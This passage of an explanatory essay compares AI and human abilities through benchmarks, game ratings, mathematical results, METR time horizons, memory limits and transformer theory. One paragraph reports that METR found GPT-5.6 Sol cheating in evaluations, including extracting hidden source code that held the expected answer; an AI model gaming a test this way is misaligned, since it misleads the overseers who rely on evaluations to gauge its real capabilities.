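The choice of tests also matters, because no analysis can find an ability that nobody tested. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models across six domains, including storytelling, and found a single factor that explained 81.5 percent of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, which suggests that a model's creativity involves more than its reasoning ability. A broader factor could still cover both, because a reasoning test measures general capability imperfectly.

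For people, *Just one g* addressed this problem by showing that separate sets of tests gave almost the same general factor. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, reports a similar result for AI systems, with a capability scale that correlates at 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models. This is weak evidence of a single ability, because Wilks's theorem predicts close agreement between almost any two weighted sums of positively correlated scores. The same scale correlates at 0.88 with release date. Zhu concludes that the data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several, partly because different benchmarks cover different models.

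### Why models might improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

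There are good reasons to expect that the abilities of AI systems rise together at least partly because of how the systems are built and sampled. Developers know which benchmarks their rivals will report, and they train their models to do well on them. They also use much of the same internet text, which covers many subjects, so a model trained on more of it will do better at both chemistry and law. And many models in the large samples are modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of thousands contains far fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

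The history of AI includes examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any person at go and could do nothing else. Language models were trained only to predict text, yet they learned to translate, summarise and answer questions, and they overtook many programs built for those tasks. That is hard to explain unless training has some general benefit. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

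We could learn more from a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had targeted. If a single underlying ability drives performance, scores on this benchmark would rise with everything else. The difficulty, as Epoch AI points out, is that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Developers could test for such an ability more directly by training a model on one skill alone and measuring the effect on its other skills. Even if everything improved, the rival explanations of *g* would remain possible, since skills might help one another without sharing a single cause.

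We can answer part of Kelly's argument from the number of separate abilities without settling this question. That argument depends on the abilities improving independently, and the ones that benchmarks measure clearly don't. In the deep world, abilities that nobody measures should be improving too, but in the contingent world they may not be improving even while every published score goes up. A machine could then look closer to surpassing us than it is.

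### Whether the line extends to people

Suppose three successive models score 70, 80 and 90 percent in algebra and 10, 15 and 20 percent at finding things in a cluttered room. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance. Now suppose a person scores 60 percent in algebra and 95 percent in the room. The newest model is 30 points ahead of the person in algebra and 75 points behind in the room. If each new model gained another 5 points in the room, the sixteenth would be the first to overtake the person. Abilities can therefore rise together but reach the human level at very different times, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are.

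A strong general factor means that an AI model that outperforms another on some tasks tends to outperform it on others. Each model's abilities can still be extremely uneven, so we have to compare a model with a person task by task to find out whether it outperforms them across the range.

We also can't simply add people to the scale that Ho and colleagues built, because its difficulty values describe what is hard for AI models. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3 and the same slope of 1, so that every model should do better on the first. If a person scores 30 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second, their capability would be about 0.15 based on the first score, far below GPT-4, and about 5.2 based on the second, far above GPT-5. Fitting the equation to both scores would give a value in between, which would predict both scores badly.

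Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their scale predicted fairly well how long a task could be before the model was likely to fail, with length measured by the time people need for the task. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't place a person on the scale, since the time describes the task and not anyone's overall ability.

Ho and colleagues projected from the trend up to late 2025 that capability would reach about 4.4 by October 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, and they are unsure which tasks a system so far above existing ones could do. Like an IQ test, the scale also can't separate two test-takers that both answer every question correctly, so it needs benchmarks that the best models sometimes fail.

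## How machines compare with the best people, task by task

If the best human performance were close to the limit of what any mind can do, machines that caught up with us should have started improving more slowly at about that point. Games are a good place to check this, because a rating system can still measure players who are better than any person.

### Chess and Go

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the chess rating system to predict results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. When A plays B, A can expect to score:

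1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect half a point. A lead of 200 rating points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91.

In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, played in tournaments at about the level of a club player, a rating of roughly 1,500. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The strongest programs are now rated about 3,650. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen at his best could expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against one of them.

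We shouldn't take the rating gap between chess programs and Carlsen quite literally, because programs earn their ratings by playing one another and rarely play people, so their ratings may not be comparable with human ones. But even if the true gap were 200 rating points smaller, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than four points in a hundred games.

The rules of chess set a ceiling on skill, which is perfect play, and it lies well above the level of the human champions. Most experts think a perfectly played game would end in a draw. The best programs now draw nearly all their games with one another from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side.

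Go programs moved through the top of the human range much faster. In 2013 the best of them needed a head start of about four stones to beat a strong professional. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, without a head start. The ratings below are DeepMind's own.

| Version | Date | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | 3,144 |
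| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Around New Year 2017 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol won four games out of five, which by Elo's formula corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. That would put Lee at around 3,500 and AlphaGo Zero about 1,700 points above him, although the estimate rests on only five games. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games. It started with random moves and overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours of playing against itself.

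Even so, a program can be far better than any professional and still lose to an amateur. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program of superhuman strength. This revealed that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly surrounding a ring-shaped group of its stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, exploited this weakness by hand and won 14 of 15 games.

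So in both games it was possible to play better than the best humans. But games are unusually favourable to machines, because the rules are complete and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is much broader than a game, and people led in it until recently. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, originally had 300 problems, ranging from late undergraduate level to a level that would challenge a Fields Medalist. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best AI score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. He had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

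The people who wrote these problems know the answers, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a machine is better at each problem than its author. It would show great breadth, since the problems come from many branches of mathematics and hardly anyone is an expert in more than a few. We need problems that nobody has solved to find out whether machines can go beyond the experts.

The most famous of these was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two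 independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had Claude join him in combining two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, then guided the work to the matching situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

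The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks current AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone, and he is right that the proof belongs to a partnership. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, which he considers an amazing feat of brute force that was of little use for anything else. This comparison is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude for writing, programming and research. Marcus also says he has heard of no new techniques in the proof, but the statement Mowshowitz quotes describes new ideas from both Alpöge and Claude, including a suggestion of Claude's that Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

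Marcus is more persuasive about where such methods will work. The proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community spent years writing. A program can check immediately whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won. Medicine and business have no comparable test, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon machines will surpass the best doctors or managers.

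Machines don't always need as much guidance as Claude had from Alpöge. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In early December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space without stretching distances beyond some fixed factor. It asks whether every such operator must keep some smaller "flat" part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that keeps no such part within itself. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*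 (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the formal version passed three independent proof checkers.

Yudkowsky points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the test of dangerously advanced AI. They chose it before anyone knew whether it would be easy for machines, whereas companies could well be announcing many other results because those problems happened to be easy. Few experts expected a solution so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting one in about 2035. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd describes, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

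Finding a proof is only part of a mathematician's work, and people are still trying to understand this one. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. In the 22 November version, the main argument still depends on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. A much shorter formal proof, of about 76,000 lines, appeared three days later. Deutsch may be right that people can eventually understand any proof, but here the machine was first and the explanation is taking longer.

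### What counts as "the best human"

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 test at MIT, where about forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19 percent of them, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, solved about 22 percent. But the teams' combined score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, was about 35 percent.

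The combined figure is higher than any one team's score because it gives people eight attempts at every problem. If each team independently had a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them would solve it 57 percent of the time. The combined score is what forty people could achieve if they always recognised which team was right. To compare a model with that score, we should give the model eight attempts too.

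Tools also make the comparison difficult. A person who uses a chess program plays as well as the program, so "the best human with tools" can never fall far behind any machine that people are allowed to use. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games are now drawn. These results reflect the strength of the programs, not the players' own ability. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing their human experts only the technology of 2010.

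The right standard depends on the question. Good and Bostrom compared a machine with individual minds. For that purpose, the best human is the best single person at each task, with paper, books and ordinary software but no AI, and with as much time as the work normally takes. We need to compare machines with the best team if we want to know whether they could outdo a company or a university. Mixing the two standards can make the same machine look superhuman or mediocre.

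Machines are well ahead of the best single person in chess and Go. They are very probably ahead on FrontierMath too, since no one person is likely to match 94 percent across so many fields. No mathematician or group of mathematicians had resolved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, which is a harder standard than any team in a competition. But the machine was also part of a team, which included Alpöge and everyone who had contributed to Mathlib. The invariant subspace problem is a cleaner comparison because the model found the argument itself.

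### Where machines have fallen short

A machine could be better than every mathematician at proving theorems and worse than an ordinary adult at a simple task. Some of the best-known gaps of this kind have closed very quickly, though many people see such gaps as the main evidence that machines lack general intelligence.

People used to be much better than machines at learning an unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player a series of small video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, ordinary people could solve the games and the leading models scored less than 1 percent. OpenAI has since reported a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Critics can no longer cite these games as something people find easy and machines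 can't do, though the score doesn't prove that the model could learn any game a person can.

Office work is harder to score than a game. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Epoch AI hires skilled researchers, so a model could miss this standard and still do the work better than a typical adult. Models are also still imperfect at operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

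Leading models also differ from one another in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167.

*NeuroCognition*, the benchmark in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looks for gaps in more basic abilities. The researchers adapted three tests that psychologists use on people:

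- In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern.
- In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker discovers a rule for matching cards from feedback alone, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning.

Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took text and picture versions of the tests. The memory test score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable errors. For example, someone who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of them avoidable errors, scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

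The top models matched or exceeded people on the text versions of all three tests, but were much less reliable on the picture versions. In the memory test, people averaged 0.96 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. On the easy version, Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.41. On the hard version, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79, with large differences between runs, and several models scored close to zero. When the researchers added a text description of what was already in the picture, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, so it could evidently plan the search but had trouble working from the image.

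These results come from 2025 models and only eleven people, so they don't show how a late-2026 model would do. Hong's results are current, but she measures models against a professional standard. Neither study therefore shows that the newest models are still worse than an ordinary adult at a simple mental task. Physical tasks, such as clearing the table in an unfamiliar kitchen, may be more likely to reveal a lasting gap, but none of these benchmarks includes any.

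### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Suppose a test has five word questions and five picture questions. A person gets two word questions and four picture questions right, while a model gets five word questions and one picture question right. Both score six out of ten, but their scores reflect different abilities. On ten new picture questions, we should expect about eight correct answers from the person and two from the model.

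Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if members with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Without it, we can still use total scores to compare people with each other and models with each other, but comparing a person with a model may mislead us.

In NeuroCognition, people found Raven's matrices much easier as pictures than as strings of symbols, while the models tended to find the symbols easier. People's average scores were 0.81 for pictures and about 0.44 for symbols, though these came from different groups. The researchers also measured how closely each model matched people in which conditions it found difficult. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro also had 0.79 and GPT-5 had 0.72, but the other eight models had correlations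 near zero or below it, and tended to do relatively better on the conditions people found harder. The two models that resembled people were among the strongest, which suggests that the mismatch could shrink as models improve, though ten models are too few to be confident of a trend.

In the memory test, the researchers gave each model a full record of its earlier moves, because a language model has no memory between turns except the text in front of it. Most people took the test without a record, and their main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. When people had the record too, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98. The test therefore measures mostly memory in people, but in models it measures how well they use information they already have.

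The AGI Score, which Dan Hendrycks and others proposed in *A Definition of AGI*, faces the same problem on a larger scale, because its ten domains come from research into how people's abilities differ. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 58 percent, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new memories. Hardly anyone has a profile like that, since a person who could store no new memories would have a severe brain injury. A healthy person who scored 58 percent would more likely be somewhat weak at many things.

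The AGI Score also can't show how a machine compares with the best people, only whether it has reached the level of an educated adult. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis gets the same ten points for mathematics as an adult who meets the standard, and no number of further theorems can make up for a point lost on memory. Scoring this way makes sense if the aim is to check whether a machine has the full range of human abilities.

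In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a task can demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a subject. Each scale runs from level 0 to level 5 and above. They had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Each system gets a profile of 18 abilities, with no overall total.

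The team drew up profiles for 15 models and used them to predict success on individual questions. For models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were right about 88 percent of the time. This is a good test of whether the scales capture something real about the models, but it doesn't yet show whether they mean the same thing for people. Human success would also have to fall as the rated demand rises, and at the same levels. Still, equal scores for a person and a machine on one of these scales are easier to interpret than equal totals, because each scale covers only one kind of demand.

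### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and gave the same tasks to AI models for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, for people who need more reliable results.

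To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical slope of about 0.6, which means that the odds of success fall by a little under half each time the task's length doubles. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would then have these chances:

| Human working time | Chance that the model succeeds |
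|---|---|
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

With this slope, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent one, or 2.4 hours. The same model can therefore seem able to handle more than a full day's work or only a few hours' work, depending on which figure is reported.

The best models' horizons have grown quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January she had predicted that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. According to Todd, the 80 percent horizon reached three hours in April, which most forecasters hadn't expected before the end of 2026.

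The figures have also become less precise. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the collection are difficult enough to make it fail. METR had already tried to fix this in January by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. However, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026), so the comparison on the longest tasks relies partly on estimates of how long people would take.

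Some models also break the rules. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more attempts to cheat than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs that involved cheating. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the words "getting harder to measure".

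Even an exact horizon would not place people and machines on one scale. In a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), one of the researchers behind it explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. The model may need only a fraction of that time. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In 2025, METR found that they were tens of times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for programming and reasoning, so a model's abilities can be much more uneven than a single figure for programming suggests.

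People don't have a time horizon in the same sense either. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who completed it, which leaves out those who tried and failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that we should compare a model's success rate with the success rate of people who attempt the same tasks, instead of with a fixed 50 or 80 percent. Suppose 40 percent of skilled people finish a 16-hour task and a model finishes such tasks 45 percent of the time. The model falls short of a 16-hour horizon at either threshold, but it is more reliable than the people. The post's forecast was that models would match people on this measure at tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with a lot of uncertainty. METR has given less weight to its human success rates, because the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks. If many of them gave up because the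 pay wasn't worth it, the comparison would make the models look better than they are.

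## Memory, speed and architecture as bottlenecks

The best models of late 2026 can settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, but none that Epoch AI tested met the standard it sets for its own staff. These uneven results make more sense if most work needs several abilities at once and the weakest limits the rest. A weak ability is a bottleneck if a better design could improve it. A machine's speed, memory and architecture (the way its parts fit together) all affect what it can work out and learn, though Deutsch thinks that minds like ours can differ only in speed and memory.

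### Holding a text and using it

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as seven unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan later lowered the figure to about four chunks, or groups of items that mean something to the person. The digits 1066 1815 1945 make only three chunks for someone who knows the dates. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives Cowan's limit as 4 ± 1 items when grouping and long-term memory help as little as possible. The number also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

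People lose track of which item belongs where before they forget the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list, so they still remembered the words.

A language model's nearest equivalent is its context window, the text it can draw on while it writes. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Comparing this with four chunks is a little unfair to people, because using a context window is more like having every page of a book open than like remembering the book.

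Keeping the book open takes a lot of storage. For each token, every layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to what the model is writing, and the value carries the information to use if it is relevant. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which has 8 key-value heads (parts that store their own keys and values). If every key and every value consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes, one token needs:

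80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB per token, or 330 GB for a million tokens. The same text would take about 4.5 MB as a plain file. The keys and values would not fit on four of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each. Designers can reduce the memory needed by storing each number in one byte, or by making more of the network share the same keys and values. Models of this size often already have 64 attention heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values, which saves seven-eighths of the space.

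A machine can hold far more text than a person can, and engineers can raise the limit further by buying more memory. Using the text well is harder. Suppose a log records every time someone sets a switch to on or off, and we ask a model for the switch's final position. The answer is in the last entry, which the model has in its context window. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) identify finding the latest entry and copying long strings as two operations that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't reliably learn to do on texts longer than those they trained on.

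Their remedy is to record only changes. If the switch starts off and the log shows five changes to on and four to off, a model can work out by counting that it is now on. When the researchers put such notes beside lines of program code, three existing models got better at giving a variable's final value. All three are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may not need the help. Still, the difficulty resembles the one Oberauer found in people, where all the items are available and the problem is telling which one applies.

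The model doesn't change when it holds or uses a text. When the session ends, the computer discards the keys and values, and the model retains nothing from the text.

### The speed of human thought

Neurons are slow, and those in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only a few times a second on average. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to measure how fast a whole person processes information. They started with an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when typing random characters, which shows that they depend on this predictability.

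Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In one event, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so each one carries about 65 bits of information. A champion who memorizes an arrangement in 5.5 seconds absorbs about 11.8 bits a second (65 ÷ 5.5), and the inspection requires no fast hand movements. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities.

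| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Ten is evidently a rough average, but these figures are all far below the 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. A neuron conveys about two bits each time it fires, so one neuron firing five times a second transmits as much information as the typist.

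The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". This matters for building robots. For conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight".

A more serious problem with treating the figure as a measure of thought is that it counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. Hitting the same key harder adds nothing, and neither does the work that goes into choosing an outcome. A chess player with 32 legal moves makes a five-bit choice, so a champion who thinks for three minutes produces about 0.03 bits a second, while a beginner who plays a random move every second produces 5. A machine with a higher bit rate than ours is faster, but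 the rate doesn't measure how good its choices are.

The finding that people think about one thing at a time may be more important. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although someone who could consider them all at once would have an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between brain and behaviour would be smaller if we could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that we know hardly anything about why we can't. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspects that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit.

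If Zador is right, making people as fast as machines will be harder than Deutsch expects. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to let brains communicate with computers faster than fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well. On their account, the limit is the speed of thinking, not of the connection, so an engineer would have to speed up or replace the part of the brain that does the thinking.

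### Fast chips that wait for memory

A modern processor cycles about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a language model doesn't write ten million times faster than a person. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. The H100's memory can deliver 3,350 GB a second, so reading all the weights at that rate takes 42 milliseconds. Generating a single stream of text requires one such read per token, which limits the output to about 24 tokens, or 18 words, a second. By the arithmetic that Zheng and Meister applied to the typist, that is about 90 bits a second, only nine times the typist's rate.

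A long context relieves the memory bottleneck but slows the model further. If the 80-layer model has a million tokens in its context, the chips must also read the 330 GB of keys and values for each new token, unless the designers have found a way to skip some of them. That brings the total to 470 GB, which takes 140 milliseconds to read. The model then produces about seven tokens a second, less than three times the typist's rate.

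Engineers can split the weights between chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight chips would read the 140 GB in about 5 milliseconds, but they would also need time to send results to one another. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between memory and processors, or between machines, can become the main bottleneck as models grow.

Running many streams of text at once is much easier than speeding up one. After the chip reads a block of weights, it can apply them to a hundred different texts before reading the next block. That gives up to 2,400 tokens a second in total, but each text still advances at 24 tokens a second. Current hardware therefore suits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence better than his speed form. Models also take in text much faster than they write it, because all the words of a book are available at once and the chip can process them together.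 When a model writes, each token depends on the one before.

These bottlenecks don't keep machines below human speed, but their lead in sequential thinking is far smaller than comparing neurons with transistors suggests.

### Projects that wait for experiments

Even a mind that thought infinitely fast would have to wait for bacteria to grow. The computer designer Gene Amdahl is known for a rule about speeding up one part of a process while the rest stays the same. If waiting takes up a share w of a project, and the thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

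1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times faster would shorten the nine years to 0.9, so the project would take 1.9 years and be about 5.3 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take a year.

| Thinking speed | 1% waiting | 10% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
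| 100 times | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why simulation can't always replace waiting for real-world results. Chemical reactions take a certain amount of time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods. AI research faces similar delays, since new methods need test runs and better chips need factories.

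Amdahl's rule covers only faster thinking, but the time spent waiting for experiments can also shrink. A better scientist may need fewer experiments, because more of their hypotheses are worth testing, and a well-equipped one can run several at once. If the ten-year project needed only half its experiments, the shortest possible time would fall from a year to six months, and the greatest possible speedup would rise from ten times to twenty.

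Human scientists wait for the same experiments, so the delay limits how far ahead of us a machine can get but doesn't keep it below us. The delay also fits the pattern of AI's successes so far, since machines have recently gone furthest beyond people in mathematics, where there is almost nothing to wait for except a proof checker.

### What a transformer can work out in one pass

If someone repeatedly rearranges a row of five numbered cups, the obvious way to find the final order is to track the order after each move, which takes as many steps as there are moves. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this for a long list of moves, because it has a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information goes only from each layer to the next, so an 80-layer model can do at most 80 layers of work in sequence, however long the list is.

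*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, although the circuits may get wider as the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several simple problems outside TC⁰: following the cups, deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points, and solving certain systems of equations. That they lie outside it depends on a conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than some neighbouring classes, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

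The restriction arises because a transformer's layers handle all the words of a text at the same time. The same feature made transformers successful, because it lets developers train enormous models on thousands of chips. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any design this parallel will probably have similar limits.

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), calculates how large an input a transformer of a given depth can handle. With 32 layers, it can solve problems like the one with the cups for up to 107 moves, and can check whether a route connects two points in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures are about 440,000 moves and 2.1 billion points. By these numbers, every four extra layers double the number of moves. The calculation assumes suitable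 weights, which training might not find, though in the paper's experiments the depth that models needed grew much as the theory predicts. A designer can also run the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs.

The more common remedy is to let the model write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. If it writes the new order of the cups after each move, every step is easy, and the text preserves the result for the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this adds very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow the cups through any number of moves. If it can grow as some fixed power of the length, such as the square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in time that also grows as a fixed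 power of the length.

Some researchers had suspected that the written steps mostly didn't contribute to the answer, because models sometimes improve even when they write meaningless filler. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a puzzle much like the cups, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote out their steps solved it at every length. When the researchers erased the steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. They also proved that no training method could prevent this on sufficiently long inputs, again because a single pass is too shallow.

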